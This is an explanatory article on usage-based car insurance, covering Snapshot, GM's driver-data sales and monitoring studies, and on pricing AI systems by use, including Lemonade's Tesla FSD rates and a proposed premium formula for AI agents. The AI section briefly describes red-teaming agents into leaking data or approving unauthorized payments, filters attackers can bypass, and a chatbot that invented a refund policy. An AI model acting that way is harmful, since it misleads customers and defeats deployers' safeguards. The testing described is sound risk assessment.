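# Usage-based car insurance as a model for insuring AI systems

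## How car insurers set prices from driving data

The price of usage-based insurance depends on recorded use or behaviour. Most experience with it comes from cars. A conventional car insurer sets a premium from factors such as age, address and claims history. A usage-based insurer also records a customer's mileage or driving behaviour and adjusts the price accordingly. Insurers and researchers now propose to price cover for AI systems from records of how much a system does and how it behaves, borrowing the logic and much of the vocabulary of the car schemes. The American insurer Lemonade already charges less for miles driven by Tesla's driving software.

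### What a premium pays for

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, the cost of running the business, and a margin for bad years. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 drivers, each driver has a 5% chance of one $10,000 claim in a year. The insurer expects 50 claims, or $500 per driver. Adding $150 for staff, commissions and claims handling, and a $100 margin, brings the premium to $750. Chance alone will sometimes produce 60 claims in a year, which uses up the whole margin.

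The $500 is an average, and individual drivers vary widely around it. One reason is exposure, the amount of insured activity, which for a car mostly means miles driven. Someone who drives 16,000 miles a year has roughly four times as many chances to crash as a neighbour who drives 4,000, yet the two may pay nearly the same flat annual premium. Insurers ask customers to estimate their annual mileage, but customers have an incentive to guess low.

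Insurance can also change how people behave. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a driver whose policy pays for dents has less reason to park carefully in a tight space. Selection, a separate problem, refers to differences in risk between people who choose a policy or programme and people who do not. If an insurer offers a discount for carrying a tracking device, careful drivers will be the keenest to accept. Their claims will be below average even if the device does not change how anyone drives.

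### Charging for distance and charging for behaviour

Economists usually trace pay-as-you-drive insurance, which charges by distance, to the economist William Vickrey, who criticized flat premiums in a 1968 article on car accidents. Vickrey argued that people with flat premiums drive more than they would if they faced the full cost, because an extra mile doesn't raise their premium but does add to the accidents that insurers and other road users pay for. Nobody then had a cheap way to record mileage, and one of his suggestions was to sell insurance with tyres, which wear down roughly in proportion to distance.

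Insurers can now record mileage easily and charge by the mile. Suppose an insurer charges $30 a month plus 5 cents a mile. A customer who drives 800 miles in a month pays $30 + (800 × $0.05) = $70. At 200 miles, the bill falls to $40. The fixed charge covers costs that don't depend on distance, such as administration and the risk of theft from the driveway. As Vickrey wanted, the per-mile charge lets drivers see how much a trip adds to their bill, which is $1 for a 20-mile trip.

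Per-mile pricing charges the same for every mile, no matter how or when the customer drives. Pay-how-you-drive insurance bases the price on driving behaviour, such as hard braking or night driving. This requires telematics, which means recording a vehicle's movement with a plug-in device, phone or built-in sensors and sending the data to another party.

Insurers collect driving data because claims are too rare for a driver's claims history to reveal much about their risk. For example, if one driver has a 4% chance of a claim each year and another has an 8% chance, the first has about an 82% chance of going five years without a claim, and the second has about a 66% chance. If an insurer initially thinks a customer is equally likely to be either driver, then learning that the customer has had five years without a claim raises the probability that they are the safer one from 50% to only about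 55%.

A driver who makes two trips a day makes 730 a year. If a safer driver brakes hard on one trip in 50 and a riskier driver on one in 25, the insurer will count around 15 hard brakes a year for the first and 29 for the second, a gap that chance would seldom produce. But hard braking helps to set a price only to the extent that people who brake hard more often also go on to make more claims, and a careful driver in heavy city traffic may brake hard quite often.

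### Progressive's Snapshot

Progressive, one of the largest American car insurers, combines both kinds of pricing in a programme called Snapshot. During the pilot, its chief executive called it "a meaningful start toward personalized insurance pricing". Justia's *Progressive Car Insurance’s “Snapshot” Experiment* (2012) raised the question of whether people would be better off if each could be a statistical pool of one. That cannot quite happen, because even a driver with a known 5% chance of a crash in a given year can't know whether they will crash that year, and insurance exists to spread that risk. Progressive also kept the older rating factors. Its *Snapshot® Privacy Statement* (2020) lists the type of vehicle, previous accidents and traffic violations alongside the driving data.

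Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* sets out the rules for Ohio. Under the newest terms, customers can enrol at any time, and those who enrol at purchase get an immediate participation discount, possibly before Progressive has recorded any trips. Customers choose between a device that plugs into the car's diagnostic port and a phone app. The app requires every driver on the policy to take part, while the device lets the customer choose which eligible cars to enrol. Customers who have taken the participation discount lose it if they don't plug in or register within 45 days.

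From then on Progressive records every trip it can detect. It counts a hard brake when the car slows by about seven miles per hour or more in one second, and a fast start when it speeds up by about nine. It adds up the minutes driven, and separately those between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends. It also looks at how regular the trips are in timing and length, and the app measures handheld phone use. According to Progressive's *Snapshot FAQ*, the plug-in device beeps at each hard brake, so the driver knows at once what counted against the score. Progressive also collects location, which it leaves out of the Snapshot result but may use for underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. As of the 2020 privacy statement, Progressive kept data from its own device and app indefinitely, and could use them to investigate a claim or hand them over under a subpoena.

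At the end of each policy period, which lasts six or twelve months, Progressive converts the data into a discount or an increase for the next one. So the price can rise. Under the newest terms the company then repeats the exercise at every renewal for as long as the policy lasts. Earlier customers got a different deal, and Progressive still lists the older versions:

| Snapshot terms, Ohio | Length of monitoring | Effect on renewal price | Leaving after 45 days |
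|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Rest of one policy period | 1% to 30% off, or no change | Return to traditional rating |
| A later version | One policy period | Anything from 20% off to 10% more | 10% charge at renewal |
| Newest | Life of the policy | Discount or increase, recalculated each period | Data already collected set the price; a surcharge applies if there are too few |

The changes make sense as answers to moral hazard and selection. Under the one-period terms, drivers had a reason to brake gently for six months and much less reason afterwards. Rescoring at every renewal gives them a reason to keep driving carefully. The oldest terms did not need a charge for leaving, because a bad score left the premium unchanged. Once a bad score could raise the price, drivers had a reason to quit before renewal if they saw one coming, and customers can follow their results as they go. If leaving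 were free, many drivers with bad scores would quit before Progressive could charge them more, while it would still have to reward those with good scores.

Progressive's *Snapshot 5.0 At A Glance Flyer*, a sales document for insurance agents, reports that 70% of customers get a discount at renewal and 50% get a double-digit discount. Consumer Reports gives an average discount of $231 for Progressive, but warns that the discounts people receive across the industry are well below the advertised maximums.

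### Data that drivers did not know they were sharing

Snapshot customers know that an insurer is tracking their driving, but many owners of General Motors (GM) cars apparently did not know that insurers were getting their data. From 2016 to 2024, GM enrolled millions of drivers in a programme called Smart Driver, which it presented as a way to improve their safety. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM promised not to share their data with insurers without permission, then sold it to brokers, who sold it on to insurers. Some drivers paid higher premiums as a result.

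*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) lists what insurers could see about a named person: how often the person drove, when each trip started and ended, how many times the driver braked or accelerated quickly, and whether the car went over the speed limit. Most customers signed up at the dealership while buying the car, and dealership staff allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling them. The states also alleged that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not in the programme. According to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, GM sold the data to the brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, and reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so GM earned only about two dollars per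 driver.

GM shut Smart Driver down in 2024, after *The New York Times* exposed the sales. In January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order that bars GM for five years from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for lenders and insurers. For 20 years GM must also get express consent before it collects or shares such data, except in a few cases such as emergencies. The largest penalty came on 29 October 2026, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle with the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia. Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026) also reports that GM must limit the driving data it collects and had already agreed in May to pay $12.75 million in California.

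Texas is still suing GM, as Smalley notes. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that GM, LexisNexis and Verisk must face most of the claims in a proposed class action by drivers (Bloomberg Law, *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data*, 2026).

The insurers' trade association asked the FTC to remove the five-year ban from the federal order, arguing that it would harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that owners of GM cars can still send their driving data directly to their own insurer, by phone app or onboard device, and receive any discount it offers.

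### Safety against privacy

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes a broader case against restricting insurers' access to driving data in *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?* (2023). Ben-Shahar argues that drivers are safer when they know an insurer is monitoring them, so restricting access leads to more deaths, and that preventing those deaths matters more than the privacy the restrictions protect. The strength of this argument depends on how much monitoring reduces crashes.

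Ben-Shahar's argument is a poor defence of what GM did. A price can make people drive more carefully only if they know about it, and according to the states, GM's customers did not know that insurers might receive data on their hard braking. The secret sales could help insurers tell good risks from bad, but any safety gain would have come from Smart Driver's feedback to drivers, which GM could have offered without selling the data. A consent rule therefore gives up little of the benefit Ben-Shahar has in mind.

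California bars insurers from using telematics to set rates, even for drivers who are willing to share their data. It is the only state that does so, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data*. Insurers there must give most weight to safety record, miles driven and driving experience, so they can base prices on distance but not on hard braking.

A 2026 California bill, AB 311, would have let drivers opt in to pricing based on their driving data. Insurers would have needed written consent, could not have penalised anyone for refusing, and could have used the data only to price private car insurance. Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Assemblymember Tina McKinnor, said it would make streets safer. The state's insurance department opposed the bill,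 warning in an email to Capitol Weekly that insurers might escape responsibility for privacy violations by outside telematics firms that the department does not oversee. The Consumer Federation of America also opposed it because it required no testing for unfair discrimination. The group conceded that telematics shows some promise for reducing crashes, so it accepts part of Ben-Shahar's premise and disagrees about safeguards. A committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026).

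Some states take a middle course and let insurers use driving data only to lower premiums. Progressive tells customers that whether risky driving can raise their rate depends partly on where they live. Under a discount-only rule, an insurer that needs to break even has to fund its discounts by raising the starting price. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost $600 a year in claims and half cost $1,000, and everyone pays $800. If the insurer cuts the safer half's price to $600 and can't charge the others more, it collects an average of $700 per customer but pays out $800. To break even, it has to raise the starting price to $1,000 and offer safe drivers 40% off. The riskier half then pays $1,000, the same as with a surcharge. A careful driver who refuses the tracker also pays $1,000, but might otherwise have kept paying $800. A regulator can prevent this by holding the starting price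 down, but then the insurer has little reason to offer anyone a large discount.

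## What monitoring does to driving and claims

Drivers who accept monitoring make fewer claims than drivers who decline it. This could be because monitoring makes people drive more safely, because safer drivers are more likely to accept it, or both. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) measures how much each explanation contributes, using 2012 to 2016 records on more than a million customers of a large, unnamed American insurer in 22 states.

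The insurer offered monitoring only once, and only to new customers. Customers who accepted got an immediate discount, averaging just under 5%, and plugged in a device that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. Monitoring lasted up to six months. The insurer then used the results to adjust the price of later policies, typically with a discount of about 7%. Once monitoring ended, it no longer recorded how these customers drove, but it still saw their claims.

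### Better driving or better drivers

Because monitoring was temporary, Jin and Vasserman could compare the same drivers with and without the device. Claims can also change over time for other reasons, so they subtracted the change among customers who were never monitored. After adjusting for differences in driver, car and coverage, they found that between the first six-month policy and later ones, claims fell by about 3 per 1,000 drivers among unmonitored customers and rose by about 6 per 1,000 among monitored customers, who no longer had the device. The difference, about 9 claims per 1,000 drivers, is the estimated effect of monitoring on driving.

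Jin and Vasserman found that drivers' claims were 23% lower during monitoring than after it. They used the later period as the baseline because they had no claims data from before customers joined the insurer. Drivers who completed the programme had the device in the car for an average of only 142 days of a six-month policy, and scaling the 23% up to the full six months gives a reduction of about 30%. The method assumes that, without monitoring, the claims of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have moved in parallel, as they did in the later periods, when neither group had a device.

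During the monitoring period, monitored drivers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than unmonitored drivers who looked the same to the insurer. Safer driving accounts for 9 of the 14, or 64%. The other 5 reflect selection, meaning that safer drivers were more likely to choose monitoring. This split matters for insuring AI systems because it is less clear that a premium can change behaviour there at all.

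The recorded data also predicted claims after monitoring ended. Jin and Vasserman found that, in the next policy period, the fifth of drivers with the best monitoring scores made 60% fewer claims than customers who had not been monitored, and the fifth with the worst scores made 40% more. So data on braking, speed and other driving behavior contain information about risk that age, address and past claims don't contain.

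Even so, most of the programme's value came from the safer driving. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring was worth about $13 per driver per year to customers and insurers combined. With no change in driving, the figure would have been about $5.

### How many drivers accept

Only about 10% to 20% of eligible customers completed monitoring. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period when they could quit without penalty and the insurer was telling them what discount to expect. Jin and Vasserman counted these people as unmonitored. This would make the programme look more effective than it was if drivers tended to quit after a crash, but only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers came within a week of the driver dropping out.

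Many of the people who declined monitoring would probably have saved money. To explain why they stayed out, Jin and Vasserman modelled how customers choose insurance and compared the savings drivers could expect with the share who signed up. The average driver behaved as if being monitored cost $93, about 12% of a year's premium. That figure may include worries about privacy, the bother of installing a device, the effort of driving carefully, or a mistaken idea of how the programme works, which Jin and Vasserman can't separate with their data. The estimated dislike was stronger among riskier drivers, which tilts the monitored group further towards safer drivers.

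Low take-up also limits how much monitoring can reduce an insurer's total claims. If 15% of new customers accept monitoring and make 30% fewer claims for six months, claims across all new customers fall by at most 4.5% in that period. The actual reduction would be a little smaller, because the drivers who accept make fewer claims to begin with.

### Fatal accidents and hard braking

Five large insurers introduced pay-how-you-drive programmes between 2008 and 2014, reaching different states in different years. In *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, Reimers and Shiller (2018) compared the number of vehicles in fatal accidents in states that got the programmes early and late. They found that the number fell by 1.6% for each additional insurer that offered a programme.

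A state might have improved its roads at about the time the insurers arrived, so the study also looked at crashes outside the state where a car was registered. Better lighting in Alabama would not help Alabama drivers in Texas, but monitoring by an Alabama insurer might. The study found a reduction in these out-of-state crashes too.

Their estimate of the effect per driver is much less certain. By 2014 the average state had 2.88 programmes, which implies about 4.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. In surveys, about 9% of drivers were enrolled. If enrolled drivers produced the whole reduction, they cut their own risk by about half.

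That is hard to reconcile with safer drivers being more likely to enrol. If the drivers who enrolled already had half the usual risk of a fatal accident, they would have made up only about 4.5% of the vehicles involved, and would have had to avoid every one of those accidents to produce the fall. The requirement is slightly looser in practice, because avoiding a collision also spares the other car. For the programme they studied, Jin and Vasserman report that Reimers and Shiller's launch dates are up to four years earlier than the insurer's own records suggest. The journal version of Reimers and Shiller's paper, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), still reports a meaningful effect on fatal accidents, but the 50% figure is best read as a rough calculation.

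Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) used daily driving records instead of accident counts in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*. They followed customers of a major American insurer for up to 26 weeks and found that the average driver's daily hard brakes fell by 21% after six months. Mileage did not fall, although it counted towards the driving score.

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 30% of some 135,000 customers enrolled, and about 35% of those left before the 26 weeks were up. Some of those who left braked hard often, so a simple average would have improved just because they were gone. The researchers therefore compared each driver with their own first week. Drivers improved more in states with higher premiums, where a discount was worth more, which suggests that money played a part alongside the feedback.

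The study has no control group, however, because the insurer recorded only enrolled drivers, and new drivers would probably have improved without monitoring. Figures in the paper's online appendix imply that hard braking fell by about 28% among drivers with less than a year's experience or on their first policy, but by only about 12% among experienced drivers. The 12% figure is probably the better estimate of how much monitoring reduces an ordinary driver's hard braking.

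### Whether per-mile prices reduce driving

Vickrey expected drivers who pay by the mile to drive less. Most estimates of how much less are projections from economic models. According to Next 10's *Auto Insurance Rates* (2019), studies of California and of the whole country consistently put the reduction at 8% to 10%. Nichols and Kockelman projected a fall of only 2.7%, or 237 miles a year, for a premium that is partly fixed and partly per mile.

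In the most direct field evidence, however, people drove more after they began paying by the mile. *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* (Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn, 2019) studied MetroMile, a start-up that typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile. MetroMile had given its recording device to volunteers who still had ordinary insurance, and many of them later became customers, so the study could compare how much the same people drove before and after they switched. Their trips became about 3% shorter, but they took more of them, and their total mileage rose by about 7%.

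Berry and colleagues offer several explanations for why customers drove more under a per-mile price, which would be expected to discourage driving. The new policy may have saved customers so much that they could afford more trips. Volunteers may have cut back on driving while testing the device and then returned to normal. Or people may have signed up just when they expected to drive more, in which case the price did not cause the increase. The paper is a preliminary draft about very early adopters, so it is weak evidence that per-mile prices fail to reduce driving. It is stronger evidence that per-mile insurance attracts people who drive less, because the average customer drove less than roughly three-quarters of Californian drivers.

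In a field experiment in Minnesota, per-mile prices reduced driving slightly. Households that could drive less did so at low prices, and higher prices did not change how much the others drove.

Fuel prices also suggest a small effect. Berry and colleagues put fuel and maintenance at 15 cents a mile, so a 6-cent insurance charge raises the cost of a mile by 40%. Recent studies suggest that drivers cut their mileage by about 1% when the cost per mile rises by 10%, so a 40% increase would mean about 4% less driving. The draft's figure is 2.9% because it divides the 6 cents by the new cost of a mile instead of the old one. Per-mile pricing clearly attracts people who drive little, but no field study has shown that it cuts driving by close to 8% to 10%.

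### Randomized trials

Random assignment removes selection bias within a trial, because chance decides which drivers get feedback or money. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-week trial in 2019 with 2,020 customers in Progressive's Snapshot programme. The phone app already measured handheld phone use, but Progressive did not yet count it towards these customers' premiums. Before the trial, the median driver handled the phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving.

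The researchers divided the drivers into six groups. Feedback was a weekly message comparing a driver's phone use with that of similar customers. The standard reward, modelled on an ordinary insurance discount, was a single payment at the end. Two other groups could earn money every week, and the messages described it as money they already had and could lose.

| Group in the trial by Delgado and colleagues | Change in handheld phone use against the control group, seconds per hour | Statistically significant? |
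|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 | No |
| Standard reward only, up to $50 | −18 | No |
| Standard reward plus feedback | −38 (14.5%) | Yes |
| Weekly reward plus feedback, up to $50 in total | −56 (21.2%) | Yes |
| Weekly reward plus feedback, up to $100 in total | −42 (16.0%) | Yes |

Neither feedback nor the standard reward produced a clear reduction in phone use by itself, but the two together did. Their effects may simply add up, since the separate estimates of 22 and 18 seconds total 40, almost exactly the reduction from the combination. Each may therefore have had a small effect that could not be distinguished from chance in the trial. Doubling the weekly money brought no further improvement. The quarter of drivers who used their phones most, presumably the ones an insurer would most like to reach, did not change at all.

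*A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,653 Snapshot customers who had been using their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. Over ten weeks, one group received a phone mount, tips, a commitment exercise, weekly goals and a competition with other drivers. That group cut handheld phone use by 20.5% compared with a control group that received only safety education. Another group received the same interventions plus money, and cut its use by 27.6%.

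The AAA Foundation's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) comes closer to testing everything insurers monitor. The researchers recruited drivers through social media, recorded them by phone for six weeks, and then assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for 12 weeks. The control group got no feedback or reward. The other three groups got weekly feedback, and their drivers could earn up to $100 for safe driving. One of these groups got feedback on all four measured behaviours at once, as insurers usually give it, while the other two got feedback focused on one behaviour at a time.

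All three groups improved by similar amounts compared with the control group, reducing speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21%, and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%. Handheld phone use did not change. That habit may be harder to change and require the kind of targeted pressure Ebert and colleagues applied.

In the AAA trial and the one by Delgado and colleagues, the app recorded the control group too, so the results show only what feedback and rewards add to recording. If people drive more carefully just because they know they are being recorded, both groups would have done so, and the comparison doesn't measure that effect. Jin and Vasserman's 30% estimate includes it, but they cannot separate it from the effect of a possible discount.

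None of these trials measured crashes, and all were too small to do so. Every 100 drivers in Jin and Vasserman's data made about 5 liability claims in six months. At that rate, the 1,449 drivers in the AAA trial would have made about 33 claims in 12 weeks, too few to detect even a large difference between groups. The protocol for the Australian *FEEDBACK trial* describes a much larger experiment to test whether feedback and money reduce crashes.

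### After monitoring ends

The studies disagree about whether safer driving lasts. In Jin and Vasserman's data, claims rose again once monitoring stopped. Reimers and Shiller found that the fall in fatal accidents came mostly in the first three years after a programme arrived. They suggest that drivers made an effort while an insurer was watching and then relaxed. Some early programmes monitored drivers for as little as 30 days. In Delgado and colleagues' study, the reductions in phone use also faded once the messages and payments ended.

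In the AAA trial, by contrast, drivers kept their gains for six weeks after the feedback and rewards stopped. The AAA Foundation concludes that this reduces the concern that insurers reward risky drivers who drive safely only while monitored. Ebert and colleagues likewise found that lower phone use lasted until the end of the insurance rating period, 25 to 65 days later.

But the apps kept recording throughout those follow-up weeks. The trials show that drivers can keep up better habits without weekly messages or further payments, but not how they drive when nobody is recording them. Jin and Vasserman observed drivers after monitoring ended, over a longer period, and measured claims, which are what an insurer pays for. Their result should count for more in deciding whether a short spell of monitoring justifies a permanent discount for safer driving.

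A lasting discount can still make sense as a reward for lower-risk drivers, since the scores kept predicting claims. But an insurer that wants the safer driving to continue probably has to keep monitoring, as Progressive does under Snapshot's newest terms.

### Drivers who refuse

Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers. Delgado and colleagues invited 17,663 Snapshot customers, who had already agreed to monitoring, and only 12% joined the trial. Insurers can see that customers who refuse a device make more claims on average, but not how those customers drive or how they would respond to being scored.

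Jin and Vasserman think their estimate is probably higher than the effect monitoring would have on an average driver, because people who refuse it may be less able to change how they drive. Someone who works night shifts in a busy city can do little about the hours or the traffic. Others may refuse because they value their privacy, and some of them may already be very safe drivers with little room to improve. But reckless drivers who refuse today might improve the most if they had to accept monitoring.

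The safety argument against privacy rules is therefore incomplete. Monitoring seems to prevent accidents among drivers who choose it, at least while they are being monitored, so a rule that stops them from sharing their data probably leads to more accidents. But the number of accidents monitoring would prevent among other drivers is unknown, and Jin and Vasserman decline to extend their results to a market in which far more drivers take part.

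## Pricing AI by use: Tesla's driving software and business agents

Progressive's Snapshot scores how a person drives. Lemonade's Autonomous Car insurance also sets the price by whether a person or a computer is steering. Since 26 January 2026, Lemonade has charged Tesla owners about half its usual per-mile rate while Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software, is in control. Researchers and insurers want to do something similar for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making payments. Insurers would count tasks instead of miles.

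### Half price while the software steers

With the owner's permission, Lemonade reads the car's data through Tesla's Fleet API, which gives other companies online access to vehicle data. The customer doesn't have to install a device or report mileage. According to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* (2026), the car sends signals every second, so Lemonade can tell which miles the software drove. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) adds that Lemonade's risk models also use the car's software version and the precision of its sensors.

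Lemonade launched the product in Arizona and brought it to Oregon a month later. EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* also lists Indiana and Colorado, and Lemonade (2026) added Missouri in September. At first a car needed Tesla's Hardware 4 computer and firmware version 2025.44.25.5 or newer. In October Lemonade extended the offer to older Hardware 3 cars running FSD V14 Lite, in states including Arizona and Colorado.

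Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software does not make a car autonomous. Lemonade's *What is Tesla FSD?* calls it a Level 2 system, which can steer, brake and handle traffic lights but requires a human to supervise constantly and take over when needed. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* tells owners to remain attentive and warns them against complacency. Lemonade is therefore insuring a driver and a program working together.

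NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* describes Lemonade's per-mile bill as a base rate plus, typically, a few cents a mile. Suppose the base rate is $40 a month, and in one month a customer drives 400 miles at 6 cents a mile while the software drives 600 at 3 cents. The bill is $40 + $24 + $18 = $82, compared with $100 if the customer had driven all 1,000 miles. The software did 60% of the driving, but the bill fell by only 18% because the lower rate doesn't apply to the base charge or the miles the customer drove. If the software had driven all 1,000 miles, the bill would have been $70.

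### Whether software miles are half as risky

Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's crash figures, which show 52% fewer crashes with FSD (14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere). Shai Wininger, Lemonade's co-founder, said the company combines Tesla's data with its own insurance data, and that FSD makes driving about twice as safe for the average driver. ProgramBusiness reports that Wininger gave no details of Tesla's data and said the agreement involved no payments between the companies. Tesla's website claims a much larger benefit, with seven times fewer major and minor collisions, or about 86% fewer. The two figures presumably come from different periods or different comparisons, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how Tesla measures it.

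Even if Tesla's figures are right, they don't support the same discount on every road. A commuter who turns FSD on only for the highway gets 50% off for miles that are 14% safer than manually driven miles on the same road.

Drivers also choose which miles the software drives. Suppose cars crash once per million highway miles and four times per million city miles, no matter who is driving. If 80% of software miles are on highways and 80% of manual miles are in cities, the software will have 1.6 crashes per million miles and human drivers 3.4. The software will look 53% safer even though it prevented no crashes. Tesla's separate figures for highways and other roads remove this distortion. But on any kind of road, drivers can take over in heavy rain or at an awkward junction and leave the software the easier miles.

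It can matter to an insurer why some miles are cheap to insure, because drivers who leave the easy miles to the software still drive the hard ones themselves. In the example, a customer who lets the software drive half their miles has as many crashes as before but pays a quarter less in mileage charges. Lemonade would eventually have to charge more for manual miles.

Tesla also sells car insurance and presumably has at least as much data as Lemonade, but its discount for using FSD is at most 10%. Electrek notes that the discount applies only to certain coverages and that drivers must use FSD at least half the time to get the full amount. Tesla may be less eager to win customers on price, or it may expect a smaller saving on claims. Recamara (2026), in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, notes that Teslas are expensive to repair and that even minor collisions can require recalibrating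 sensors. If FSD mostly prevents small bumps, halving the number of crashes would cut the cost of claims by less than half.

The US road safety regulator is also examining the software's safety record. According to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*, the regulator opened an investigation of about 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025 after reports of traffic violations.

Lemonade's claims data could be a better test than Tesla's crash counts. Lemonade could apply Jin and Vasserman's method to the total claims per mile of customers who start using FSD, using Tesla owners who never use it as the comparison group. Counting all of a customer's miles would remove most of the effect of drivers choosing which miles the software drives. Robotaxis largely avoid this problem because they have no driver to take the harder miles. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by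 the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers now price robotaxis by distance.

### A premium formula for AI agents

A deployer is the business that puts an AI system to use and usually buys the insurance. One deployer might have an agent that occasionally summarizes internal documents, while another uses many agents to answer every customer call. Insurers typically estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue, which could be the same for both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI use directly and compares this to telematics in commercial vehicles.

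The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and maintains a safety standard for them called AIUC-1. The co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim. Their proposed formula is:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation risk loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

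The values in this table are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of one incident | $20,000 |
| Probability | Chance of an incident per task | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exposure | Tasks during the policy | 2,000,000 |
| System specifications | Adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | 0.8 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the industry it works in | 1.5 |
| Accumulation risk loading | Extra charge for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once | 1.25 |
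| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | 20% |

The first three factors give expected losses of $40,000. The next three multiply to 1.5, which raises the figure to $60,000, and dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $75,000. If the deployer's agents perform four million tasks instead of two million, the premium doubles to $150,000.

Insurers can often estimate severity from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, because a chatbot that gives bad financial advice creates much the same liability as an employee who does. The sector factor reflects, for example, that mistakes in financial services can lead to fines and lawsuits that mistakes in managing a shop's stock would not. Trout and colleagues want large discounts for strong safeguards, and cite cyber insurers that take up to 25% off for good security. An agent designed so that it can't follow new instructions from text on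 a web page would get a bigger discount than one with a filter that a clever attacker could get past.

The formula could count safeguards twice. If the one-in-a-million figure comes from testing the agent with its safeguards on, it already includes their benefit, and the factor of 0.8 applies a second discount for them. Without that factor, the premium would be $93,750. The formula also has no term for the insurer's running costs, which would have to come out of the 20% margin. Those costs could be high, since Trout and colleagues describe thorough underwriting of AI as very hands-on.

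A fixed price per task could also go out of date quickly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

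### Tests in place of claims history

Car insurers can check a driving score against many past claims, but AI insurers have few claims so far, and those may involve systems that have since changed. Trout and colleagues propose using tests to make up for the missing data. In a performance evaluation, testers estimate the probability of failure by running the agent on realistic versions of its normal work and counting how often it fails. In red teaming, they try to make it leak customer data or approve unauthorized payments, which shows how bad an incident could get. If several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the error spreads.

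These tests measure the system a deployer actually uses. This matters because two products can fail at very different rates even when they are built on the same foundation model, a general AI model that many products share.

But testing is a poor way to measure rare failures. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a costly failure, the true rate could be as high as about 300 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the premium in the example would be $22.5 million instead of $75,000. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

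Testers can instead count small, common errors, much as Progressive counts hard brakes. An insurer would then need to know how many of these errors lead to a claim, which it can learn only from claims. For now, tests are probably better at showing which of two agents is riskier than at showing how much to charge for either.

Insurers have sometimes priced a new technology well with very little data. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, while a government report from the time had estimated one per 20,000.

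### From audits to data feeds

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring to develop in two stages. In the first, auditors check each deployer against a detailed standard covering technical safeguards, plans for handling incidents and the points at which a human takes over. Testers repeat the performance evaluations or red teaming often, for example every quarter, and auditors repeat the full audit every year. If they find problems, the deployer gets time to fix them before being checked again. If it doesn't fix them, it could pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

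This is close to what Trout's employer already offers. AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests and is the only one of the four standards and frameworks the report compares that has a quarterly revision schedule. Trout and colleagues disclose the conflict of interest and discuss the standard's disadvantages, such as its rigidity and the burden it puts on companies.

Audits like these are too expensive for many smaller companies. In the second stage, insurers would get telemetry, the data a software system records about its own operation, from cloud companies and the providers of foundation models. With these partnerships, an insurer could follow a deployer's use of AI without visiting it, as Lemonade follows a Tesla. The proposed data cover several things:

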